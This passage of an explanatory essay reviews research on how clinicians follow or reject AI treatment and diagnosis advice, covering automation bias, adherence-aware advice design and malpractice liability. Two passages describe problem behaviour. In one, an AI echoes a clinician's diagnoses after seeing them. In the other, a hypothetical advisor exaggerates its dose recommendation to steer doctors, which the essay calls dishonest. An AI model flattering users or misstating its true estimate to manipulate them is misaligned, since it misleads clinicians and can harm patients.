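| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Each figure is a difference from the doses doctors chose for the same patients without advice. The differences were statistically significant when doctors saw the AI's recommendations, but not when they saw other doctors' doses. Adding an explanation had no measurable further effect, and doctors who called the explanations useful followed the advice no more closely than those who didn't.

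Doctors' prescriptions also became more varied when the advised dose was higher than usual, and more alike when it was lower. One possible reason is that some doctors accept a higher dose and others refuse it. Since nobody knows the best dose for these patients, the experiment can't show whether the right doctors changed their prescriptions.

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 US doctors on a case with accepted answers. The doctors watched an actor describe chest discomfort, answered four multiple-choice questions, and could revise each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white man play the patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

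Much of the gain came from the question about what to do with the patient. Only 12% of doctors initially chose the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose a daily low dose and a stress test within two or three days. An advisor kept close to the evidence-based guidelines would have been right, but one kept close to what these doctors did would have recommended the stress test.

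But the result depended on the advice being good. When Goh and colleagues repeated the question on later versions of GPT-4, the model sometimes recommended the stress test. That advice would have confirmed the mistake of doctors who had already chosen the test, and might have led some who had chosen correctly to switch. The experiment shows that doctors are willing to change their minds, which helps patients only when the advice is better than the original plan.

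Doctors don't seem much more suspicious of AI advice either. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-written consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They also adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate, whichever source they believed the advice came from. Treating the two alike is sensible if they are equally good, but doctors who do so will miss the difference if the AI's advice is worse in some kinds of case.

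### When researchers plant errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into GPT-4o's suggestions for three of the cases. In one of these, the patient had drooping eyelids and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disease. The altered suggestion was ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and it cited a test result that didn't appear in the case.

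Across six cases, doctors offered sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed advice on three of the cases averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 20). If the flawed advice caused the whole unadjusted gap, it lowered scores on those three cases by about 23 points. The effect on doctors who read the errors was probably larger, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the AI. Everyone took the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

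*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) summarises a larger 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 US clinicians evaluated cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI. Highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction did little to help.

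Other results are more favourable to doctors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which persuasive explanations of language models' wrong diagnoses lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Familiarity with the task may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly rejected wrong advice about a skin problem, and another in which specialists in reading X-rays were much better than other doctors at rejecting bad advice about them. If so, clinicians judge advice best in cases they would have decided well alone, where they least need an advisor.

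### Learning from patients' outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians who are too trusting at first notice when bad advice leads to bad results. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

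| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

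In the first experiment, many patients went without a useful drug because of a false label. In the second, physicians believed the label and also concluded that a useless drug worked.

The first result is easier to excuse than the second. A typical physician in Experiment 1 treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, the two recovery rates could differ by up to 28 percentage points by chance, so no individual physician saw strong evidence against the label. In Experiment 2, a typical physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at similar rates. Chance could make a useless drug look somewhat effective, but not as effective as the physicians rated it. Some physicians may have rated the recovery rate among treated patients (70%) instead of the difference the drug made, which would explain the rating of 67.6 but not why it fell to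 47.2 for patients with the other label.

Following the advice also reduced the evidence available to correct it. Physicians in Experiment 1 left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how that group fared without the drug.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the label may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them that the system was experimental. In practice, clinicians know much more about the patient but get worse feedback. They rarely see 60 similar patients in a row, outcomes may take weeks, and many other things affect who recovers. If physicians didn't correct a false label under such simple conditions, designers shouldn't count on clinicians to learn from experience alone which of an advisor's departures are harmful.

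### Who is right when the doctor and the AI disagree

For some diagnoses, researchers can establish the right answer afterwards and check who was right. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* had clinicians diagnose ear images before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. In 499 of 1,300 assessments, the clinician's first answer differed from the AI's.

| | Disagreements | Accepted the AI's diagnosis | Final diagnosis right after accepting | Final diagnosis right after rejecting |
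|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 499 | 79% | 96% | 32% |
| Professors | 76 | 66% | not given | 42% |
| Senior residents | 187 | 84% | not given | 47% |
| Junior residents | 236 | 80% | not given | 17% |

When the AI disagreed with them, the clinicians accepted its diagnosis in at least 84% of the cases in which it was right and at most 33% of those in which it was wrong. The exact rates depend on how often the clinician and the AI were both wrong after the clinician rejected the AI's diagnosis. Across all 1,300 assessments, the clinicians corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

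Even so, clinicians ended up with a wrong diagnosis in most of the cases where they rejected the AI's answer. If clinicians had always accepted the AI's answer in a disagreement, they would have been right between 379 and 450 times. They were actually right 412 times, so the figures don't show whether their judgment improved on the AI's.

Treatment advice seldom has an answer this clear, so researchers usually ask experts to rate it. Zeltzer and colleagues (2025), in *AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions*, compared an AI's recommendations in virtual urgent care with the doctors' final decisions. HealthDay's *AI recommendations more often better quality for virtual care visits* (2025) reports that the AI's recommendations more often received the better rating. The doctors may never have looked at the AI's advice, so the ratings don't show that they considered good advice and rejected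 it. The software also withheld its advice when its confidence was low, so the comparison leaves out the cases where the AI was most likely to be wrong.

More recent systems have done well against doctors on difficult diagnoses. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO was more accurate than generalist physicians, at a lower estimated testing cost, in a simulation where both chose which tests to order. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists similar results for other systems, including OpenAI's o3 on complex cases. Stronger models than o3 are now available. These studies measure how often the AI is right, but not whether a doctor who sees its answer can tell when it is wrong.

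A clinician's filter can go from useful to harmful as advisors improve. Suppose a helpful departure gains 2 points, a harmful one loses 3, and a clinician accepts 70% of helpful departures and 30% of harmful ones. If 60 of 100 departures are helpful, the clinician's choices gain 48 points, while accepting everything gains 0. If 90 are helpful, the clinician's choices gain 117 points, compared with 150 for accepting everything. With these values, filtering gains less than accepting everything once more than about 78% of departures are helpful.

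epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a JAMA article, warns that physician supervision may sometimes lower accuracy. It adds that 75% of studies on algorithmic advice found some aversion to algorithms, which was strongest among experts. ACP Hospitalist's *When AI plays doctor* (2025) describes a 2023 radiology analysis which concluded that hospitals should give most cases to either a radiologist or an AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The case for removing clinician review is much weaker for choosing a vasopressor dose, because that task isn't self-contained and its answer can't be checked later as a scan reading often can.

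### What might help clinicians judge advice

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they have a poor record. They did not measurably change prescribing in the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, and they did little to protect clinicians from the biased predictions about respiratory failure. Eye-tracking in the simulated ward suggests one reason. Doctors looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not pay more attention to its explanations or look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often. Only 19 of the 38 doctors had usable eye-tracking data, so the study could have missed small differences.

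Warnings may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students classified images of tissue with advice from an AI. Those warned beforehand about how often the AI made mistakes took on less of its bias. But students doing an unfamiliar task don't represent doctors well. A general warning also doesn't identify which advice is wrong, so it could make a doctor reject more good advice along with the bad, which would gain nothing in the opening example.

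The evidence for asking doctors to commit to an answer before seeing the advice is weak, though the idea seems sensible. Bihorac describes an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgment first didn't improve their overall accuracy. *Tool to teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 70 US clinicians in which average scores didn't differ significantly between seeing the AI's opinion first (85%) and giving their own first (82%).

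That trial revealed a problem with letting the AI see the clinician's answer first. In an analysis of 58 exchanges, an AI that had seen the clinician's three suggested diagnoses included all three in its own answer 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its answer included all three only 3% of the time. Apparently, an AI that has seen the clinician's plan can move toward it even without a penalty for departures. Its agreement is then weak evidence that the plan is right, so clinicians would do better to record their plan where the AI can't see it until it has given its advice.

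Showing clinicians the software's confidence level looks more promising. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* examined 920 AI-assisted reviews of tissue samples by pathologists. In 19 reviews, the pathologist and the AI both missed a cancer. All 19 came from six cases, and the AI's confidence was low in every one. In four of those cases, pathologists had found the cancer when they worked without the AI. A prominent low-confidence warning might have prevented some of these errors, although the study didn't test one. Such a warning wouldn't prevent errors where the software's confidence is high.

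A clinician could also see how the advisor performed on similar past cases. Suppose the 100 departures in the opening example are split evenly between two groups of patients, and 45 of 50 departures are helpful in the first group but only 15 of 50 in the second. A clinician who knows this can accept every departure in the first group and none in the second, for a gain of 90 − 15 = 75. This is more than the 70/30 clinician's gain of 48, and it requires no insight into individual patients.

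For diagnoses, a hospital could compile such a record by comparing the advisor's answers on old cases with the final diagnoses. For treatments, the performance figures would mostly be off-policy estimates, which a clinician might mistake for facts. Records based on few cases are also imprecise. If the advisor was right in 30 of 40 similar cases, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 88%.

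*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared several displays, including the AI's overall performance figures and an explanation by examples. In negative cases, participants recommended a confirmatory test 45% of the time with the performance figures, 40% with the examples, and 30% with a standard checklist score instead of the AI. The difference between the examples and the checklist was not significant. Ordering a throat swab is a reasonable response to doubt, but there is no equivalent for a patient in septic shock who needs a decision in minutes.

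Displays of confidence and past performance contain only information the software already has, so a designer could use that information to withhold weak recommendations instead of leaving the clinician to screen them. Clinicians can add to that screening only by using information the software lacks, such as how the patient looks.

### Good advice that looks unsafe

Festor and colleagues counted a dose as unsafe if most clinicians would consider it inappropriate. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. The 83% therefore measures how well doctors recognise advice that other doctors would reject, not whether they can recognise advice that would harm the patient. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually high or low dose could be right for some patients.

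A correct departure from practice can look exactly like an unsafe one. Before the trials of blood pressure targets in older patients, an advisor that recommended letting pressure fall toward 60 mmHg would have seemed to undertreat them. An explanation might not have helped. In the study by Nagendran and colleagues, several doctors objected that the measurements behind the AI's advice made no physiological sense. When advice is based on a pattern unknown to doctors, they will often find the explanation implausible.

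In the simulation, clinicians stopped 83% of the recommendations that looked unsafe and 29% of those that looked ordinary. At those rates, the 100 departures in the opening example would produce a gain of about 65 if every harmful departure looked unsafe and every helpful one looked ordinary. The gain would be smaller if half of the helpful departures looked unsafe too.

| | Helpful | Harmful | Share accepted | Net gain |
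|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departures that look ordinary | 30 | 10 | 71% | +21 |
| Departures that look unsafe | 30 | 30 | 17% | −5 |

The total gain falls to 16. Blocking every departure in the second row would raise it to 21, even though half of those departures would have helped patients. Clinicians who judge advice by its familiarity apply a closeness constraint of their own, so recommending unfamiliar treatments to them achieves little. If they could accept 70% of the helpful departures in the second row and only 30% of the harmful ones, the row would add 15 to the total, and blocking it would be a mistake.

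Researchers could test which of these is closer to the truth by showing doctors a mix of unusual treatment recommendations, some supported by recently completed trials and some contradicted by them, and counting how many of each the doctors accept. They would have to do this before the trial results became public, because afterwards doctors could answer from knowing the results.

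## Choosing advice with the clinician's response in mind

If clinicians will almost always reject the best treatment for a patient, an advisor may do more good by recommending a smaller improvement that they will accept.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, offer a way to calculate this. Their model judges an advisor by the treatment that patients end up receiving:

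π_eff = θ · π_alg + (1 − θ) · π_base

Here π_alg is the advice, π_base is what clinicians do without it, and θ is the probability that a clinician follows the advice. If θ is 0.3, patients get the recommended treatment 30% of the time and usual care the other 70%. The designer looks for the advice that makes this mixture, π_eff, as good as possible.

### Small changes and large ones

For a single decision, the adjustment makes no difference if clinicians follow all advice with the same probability θ. A change worth 3 points is then worth 3θ on average and a change worth 1 point is worth θ, so the larger change is still the better advice. The best advice changes only if clinicians accept some treatments more readily than others. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet think it plausible that doctors follow a recommended dose more often when it is close to their usual one, and they extend the model to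 give each treatment its own θ.

Suppose a small change to usual care is worth 1 point and clinicians make it 80% of the time when the software recommends it. A large change is worth 3 points, but they make it only 20% of the time. Recommending the small change gains an average of 0.8 points per patient, and recommending the large one gains 0.6. The large change becomes the better recommendation if clinicians follow it more than about 27% of the time (0.8/3).

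It is uncertain whether adherence falls this steeply, because few studies have measured it. Radiologists do report trusting an AI less when it disagrees with them. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, 51% said they trusted the software when it agreed with their own reading and 3% when it conflicted with their first impression. However, the survey asked about trust, not adherence, and didn't distinguish small disagreements from large ones.

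The calculation also assumes that clinicians are equally likely to reject advice whether or not it suits the patient. Suppose the large change improves outcomes by 8 points for half of patients and worsens them by 2 for the other half, so the average gain is still 3. The table shows three ways clinicians could accept it 20% of the time.

| Accepted where it helps | Accepted where it harms | Average gain per patient |
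|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.1 |

In the first row, the large change beats the small one even though clinicians reject it four times out of five. An advisor that chose its advice by overall adherence would not recommend it. The designer needs to know the average gain among patients whose clinicians accept the advice. In this example, that gain must exceed 4 points for the large change to be worth recommending.

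Studies of businesses show that rejections can be selective in this way. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode 71% of the software's recommendations and lowered profitability by 5.8%. But the overrides raised profitability for newer products with growing sales, probably because the software had little sales history to learn from. Making the advice on those products easier to accept might have lowered profits.

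Rejected advice can also make clinicians less willing to follow later advice. Suppose each rejection lowers adherence to the next 20 recommendations by 5 percentage points, and each of those recommendations is worth 1 point if followed. Each rejection then loses 1 point in total. At the original adherence rates, the small change is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, and the large one is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The large change is the better recommendation only if clinicians would follow it more than 40% of the time, up from 27% without this effect.

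That penalty is invented, and an unusual recommendation could instead increase a clinician's trust if the clinician tries it and sees the patient improve. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet doubt that anyone could solve a model in which advice and trust keep changing each other, at least for long courses of treatment. They suggest estimating adherence from clinicians' recent decisions and updating the advice as adherence changes.

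If the software recommends what the clinician was going to do anyway, nobody can tell whether the clinician followed the advice. A designer who avoids recommending large changes because they expect clinicians to rarely follow them will also never find out if that expectation was wrong. Occasionally recommending a large change, when the evidence for it is good, would help show whether clinicians follow such advice.

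### When one decision depends on the next

If treatment involves several decisions, partial adherence can turn good advice into bad advice, even when clinicians follow every recommendation equally often. Suppose an advisor recommends a new drug and then, a day later, a lower dose of it. The new drug is worth 1 point more than usual care if the clinician lowers the dose, and 9 points less otherwise. Clinicians unfamiliar with the drug lower the dose only when they follow the advice to do so. The average gain from recommending it is

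θ · [θ · 1 − (1 − θ) · 9] = θ · (10θ − 9)

With perfect adherence, patients gain 1 point. At 80% adherence they lose 0.8 points on average, and at 50% they lose 2. The advice does harm unless clinicians follow it more than 90% of the time, even though each recommendation is correct and clinicians who don't follow it just revert to their usual practice.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet work through an example with the same structure, in which the break-even adherence is 95%. They also prove that for any adherence below 100%, there is some problem in which advice chosen without accounting for adherence does worse than current practice by an arbitrarily large margin. They construct that problem to make the loss large, so the proof shows that such losses are possible, but not that they are typical.

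Their simulation of drug dosing gives milder results. A simulated patient moves between five levels of health, and may die, while receiving a low, medium or high dose each period. Higher doses protect sicker patients but score fewer points because they are more invasive. The ideal policy gives the low dose at the two healthiest levels and the high dose at the other three.

| What clinicians do without advice | Largest loss from ignoring adherence | Ideal policy is still the best advice if adherence is at least |
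|---|---|---|
| Always give the low dose | 6.5% | 82% |
| Always give the medium dose | 1.0% | 51% |
| Always give the high dose | about 0% | 20% |

The losses are expressed as fractions of the best total score possible at the same adherence. They depend a good deal on the clinicians' habits. A clinician who forgets to raise the dose for a very sick patient does more damage than one who forgets to lower it for a healthy patient, so the advisor has more to allow for in the first case.

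Advice chosen for the correct θ never does worse than current practice in this model, because the designer can always recommend current practice. If the designer knows only a range for θ, planning for the lowest value gives the best guaranteed result. But both results assume that the designer knows what each treatment does. When treatment effects are estimated from hospital records, errors in the estimates could easily matter more than a few percent lost to imperfect adherence.

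Allowing for clinicians' responses can also move advice further from existing practice. In the laboratory studies, many clinicians moved part of the way toward the recommended dose. Suppose the best dose is 10 units, and a clinician plans to give 6 but usually moves halfway toward the recommended dose. Recommending 10 would lead to a dose of 8, while recommending 14 would lead to a dose of 10. An advisor built only to improve the final dose would therefore recommend 14, and a colleague who followed that advice in full would give an overdose. Any safety limit should apply to both the recommended dose and the dose the designer expects clinicians to give.

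Exaggeration is also dishonest if clinicians take the recommendation to be the software's best estimate. Recommending the 1-point change when the software calculates that another change is worth 3 points raises a similar but less dangerous problem. The designer should at least tell clinicians that the software takes their likely response into account.

### Uptake is not safety

A designer may keep advice close to existing practice because clinicians reject unfamiliar treatments, or because those treatments may harm patients. Both reasons can lead to the same recommendation today but call for different responses later.

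In the opening example, suppose training raises adherence to the large change from 20% to 30%. Recommending it now gains an average of 0.9 points, more than the 0.8 from the small change, so low adherence is no longer a reason to avoid it. But training clinicians to accept a treatment doesn't show that it works. If the estimate of 3 points came from a handful of patients and the treatment actually makes patients 3 points worse off, the same training would increase the average loss from 0.6 to 0.9 points.

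Using one penalty for both problems would therefore be a mistake. If a designer raised β because clinicians were reluctant, the penalty might stay high after they changed their minds. If the designer lowered β because a training course had gone well, the software might start recommending treatments that lack good evidence. The limit based on evidence should depend on the treatment and the data. Any adjustment for uptake should be based on the clinicians who receive the advice and change when they do.

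Better explanations might also make clinicians more likely to follow the advice, though explanations had no measurable effect on prescribing in the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues. Practical training may work better when clinicians hesitate because they haven't used a treatment before. In the two-step example, teaching clinicians to lower the dose the next day would remove the danger even if they never looked at the second recommendation.

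### Predicting deviations in a warehouse

The clearest test of advice that anticipates people's responses is *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a study done with the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Alibaba uses software to tell warehouse workers which box to use for each order and how to pack it. The instructions were meant to fill boxes as fully as possible. Workers departed from them for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing.

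Sun and colleagues distinguish departures by their cause. Sometimes workers have information that the software lacks. For example, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet mention that the software didn't account for whether items could fold or compress, so workers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended. In other cases workers can't or don't want to carry out a complicated packing plan, so they take a larger box instead.

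The researchers trained a model to predict which orders would lead workers to switch to a larger box. For those orders, a new version of the software changed its instructions in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. Among the orders the model had picked out, workers switched to a larger box 29.5% of the time with the old version and 23.8% with the new one. Average packing time for these orders fell by 4.5%.

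Because the assignment was random, the new instructions almost certainly caused the improvement. The researchers measured packing time as well as how often workers followed the software, since a designer can raise adherence just by asking less of workers. The gain is modest, though, and applies only to the orders the model targeted. With the old version, workers didn't switch to a larger box for about 70% of these orders, so the new version probably assigned some larger boxes that workers didn't need.

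The method targeted switches to larger boxes, which mostly reflect difficulty, and left workers free to use a smaller box when they saw that one would do. A medical advisor could usefully make a similar distinction. It could allow for a busy ward's inability to check a patient every 30 minutes, without trying to prevent rejections based on something the doctor saw at the bedside. These cases would be harder to tell apart in a hospital. A switch to a larger or smaller box is easy to see, but a doctor who gives less fluid than recommended might be using good judgment or just following habit. Mistakes would also be more serious, since they could harm a patient rather than waste some cardboard.

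### Offering several acceptable treatments

An advisor doesn't have to choose between the best treatment and the most acceptable one if it can show both. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, developed a method that recommends a set of treatments with similar expected results and lets the clinician pick. They require that

V(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) · V*(s)

where V*(s) is the best value achievable for a patient in state s, and V(s) is the value if the clinician makes the worst choice from the recommended set at every decision. The margin ζ (zeta) is the share of value that the designer is willing to give up in exchange for choice.

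The condition has to cover later decisions as well as the current one, so Tang and colleagues assume the clinician will make the worst permitted choices later on. If they instead assumed ideal later treatment and listed every option within 5% of the best, a clinician who took an option 5% worse at each of five decisions could leave the patient with only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the best value. The proof that their method works covers only problems in which a patient never returns to an earlier state, so it doesn't strictly apply to their hospital data.

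Those data covered 20,940 patients with sepsis, and the researchers defined states and dose combinations much as in the AI Clinician. They allowed only combinations that clinicians had used at least five times in a state. With a margin of 5%, half the states had more than one recommended treatment. The options were often similar amounts of fluid without a vasopressor, and healthier patients had more options than sicker ones.

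The reward counted only survival, which helps explain why so many treatments came out nearly equal. Two doses may give the same chance of survival but differ in side effects, cost or invasiveness. The software leaves the clinician and patient to weigh these differences, along with the patient's preferences and what equipment is available. This seems sensible, because a doctor can ask how much a particular patient minds a treatment, which a designer would struggle to put a number on.

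Showing several near-equal treatments can also bring advice closer to practice with little loss of benefit. If one of them is what clinicians usually do, the software can list it first. Suppose usual care is worth 90 points, treatment A is worth 100, and the more familiar treatment B is worth 96. If the software recommends only A, 40% of clinicians follow it, for an average gain of 4 points. If it recommends only B, 80% follow it, for a gain of 4.8. If it shows both, and 40% choose A while another 40% choose B, the gain is 6.4. The advantage shrinks if clinicians who would have accepted A choose B instead, and it disappears if the extra choices make them stop reading. With 10% choosing A and 50% choosing B, the gain is only 4.

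A 5% margin can sacrifice much more than 5% of the improvement over usual care. In the example, choosing B loses 4% of the total value but 40% of the improvement. Tang and colleagues estimated a value of 91.6 for their best policy and 73.1 for clinicians, so a 5% margin amounts to about a quarter of the apparent improvement. Estimates like these tend to be too high. If the best policy's true value were 76, the margin would be 3.8 points, which is more than the policy's 2.9-point advantage over clinicians, and the recommended set could include treatments worse than usual care.

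Treatments can also be rated "nearly equal" because of a flaw in the data. For some patients, the method rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients may be so ill that their outcomes are similar either way. Confounding is at least as likely an explanation, since clinicians give the highest doses to the sickest patients. A clinician who saw both options on the screen would have good reason to doubt the software's assessment of the patient.

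### What jurors make of doctors who reject or follow AI advice

A doctor who departs from usual care on a computer's advice may have to justify the decision in court. In most malpractice cases, a patient has to show that the doctor's care fell below the standard expected of a competent colleague, and that this caused an injury. Courts have traditionally judged that standard by what doctors customarily do.

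Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, warned that liability law could discourage doctors from accepting unusual advice. A doctor who follows standard care has some legal protection, while one who gives non-standard care because an AI recommended it may be liable if the patient is harmed. Doctors might therefore use AI only to confirm decisions they have already made, as MedTech Dive summarised the argument. The law would then keep AI advisors close to existing practice even if their designers did not constrain them.

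*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the idea on potential jurors. Each participant read about a doctor treating a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

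Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts usually rely on medical experts they appoint themselves.

| Advice and response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
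| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Participants judged doctors most harshly for rejecting advice to give the standard dose. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, participants in 2020 judged doctors slightly more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it, while the later samples showed no significant difference. The fear that jurors would punish doctors for following non-standard advice seems exaggerated, at least in this case. This is a little surprising because the non-standard dose was five times the standard one.

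However, when an AI recommends an unusual treatment, a doctor who sticks to standard care loses some legal protection. In the first and last rows, the patient receives the same standard dose and suffers harm, and only the AI's recommendation differs. Among US adults in 2020, the doctor's rating fell from 5.77 to 4.55 when the AI had advised something else, and in 2023 it fell from 5.45 to 5.03. A hospital that cares about lawsuits therefore has a reason to buy an advisor that seldom disagrees with its doctors, whether or not the disagreements would help patients.

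Participants rated one invented case, without lawyers or opposing experts, and a small difference in ratings may not change a verdict. In the experiments, the patient has also always been harmed. A doctor who expects the unusual treatment to work better also expects fewer injured patients, and that could affect the risk of being sued more than how a jury would view each injury.

Mock jurors also judge radiologists harshly for missing something an AI found. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, describes a study in NEJM AI in which the AI flagged a problem, the radiologist disagreed and the patient suffered serious harm. Participants sided with the patient 72.9% of the time when the radiologist had missed a brain bleed and 78.7% of the time when the radiologist had missed a lung cancer.

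Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, in the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. Compared with the case that didn't mention AI, the AI's disagreement added about 17 percentage points to the radiologist's risk of being found liable for the same mistake and injury.

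This doesn't contradict the finding that doctors can reject unusual advice without much penalty, because reporting a visible brain bleed is standard care. The radiologist is most like the doctor who rejected the standard dose, who also received the worst ratings. The study offers little evidence about how people would judge a doctor who turns down a treatment that looks experimental.

In the version where both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from a half to a third once they knew how often the AI's all-clear was mistaken. Bettelheim reports that knowing the error rates also made participants more lenient toward radiologists who had disagreed with the AI.

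Jurors have good reason to want this information, because they see only the case in which the AI's flag was right. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* found that AI services detected 95.9% of real bleeds but also flagged 12.65% of scans that showed no bleed, compared with 0.17% for radiologists who could see the AI's results. If 5% of a hospital's scans show a bleed, then at those rates a radiologist who accepted every AI flag would be wrong about roughly 70% of the flagged scans.

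Fear of such a verdict could make clinicians less likely to reject bad advice. The clinician in the earlier example gained 48 points by accepting 70% of helpful departures and 30% of harmful ones. If worry about lawsuits raised those rates to 85% and 60%, the gain would fall to 102 − 72 = 30, even though the clinician would accept more good advice. In radiology, this would probably mean extra scans. Michael Bernstein, who led the mock-jury study, told Axios that he worries about this kind of "defensive medicine."

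Changing how doctors work may reduce the pressure. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later study by the same team of a similar case. About 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist reviewed the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist reviewed it twice. A second review takes time, and the study didn't test whether it catches more bleeds.

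### Who answers for a departure

Doctors' organisations want the law to shift some of this risk to others. In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA wants hospitals, insurers and software vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

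At present a developer can sometimes avoid liability by leaving the decision to the doctor. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable, because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Under such an arrangement, the doctor rather than the developer bears most of the liability when a departure from existing practice turns out badly.

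Shifting liability would probably change the advice as well as who pays for mistakes. A doctor with legal protection could accept an unusual recommendation more readily, so getting doctors to follow the advice would be a weaker reason for keeping it close to existing practice. But a vendor that had to pay for injuries would have a new reason to keep it close, since standard care is easier to defend. Liability for injuries also doesn't reward a vendor when patients do better than they would have under usual care. The AMA's proposals could therefore make doctors more willing to accept unusual advice but software less likely to offer it.

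US regulation of medical software doesn't directly require advice to match usual practice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that counts as a medical device, but much of the AI that hospitals use doesn't. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software isn't a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption.

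The condition about independent review may still favour familiar advice. A doctor can check a recommendation based on a published guideline by reading the guideline. A recommendation to start vasopressin early, based on a pattern across 14 measurements that no guideline mentions, is much harder to check. A developer could avoid this difficulty by limiting the system to recommendations that guidelines already support, or could accept regulation as a device and provide evidence for departing from the guidelines.

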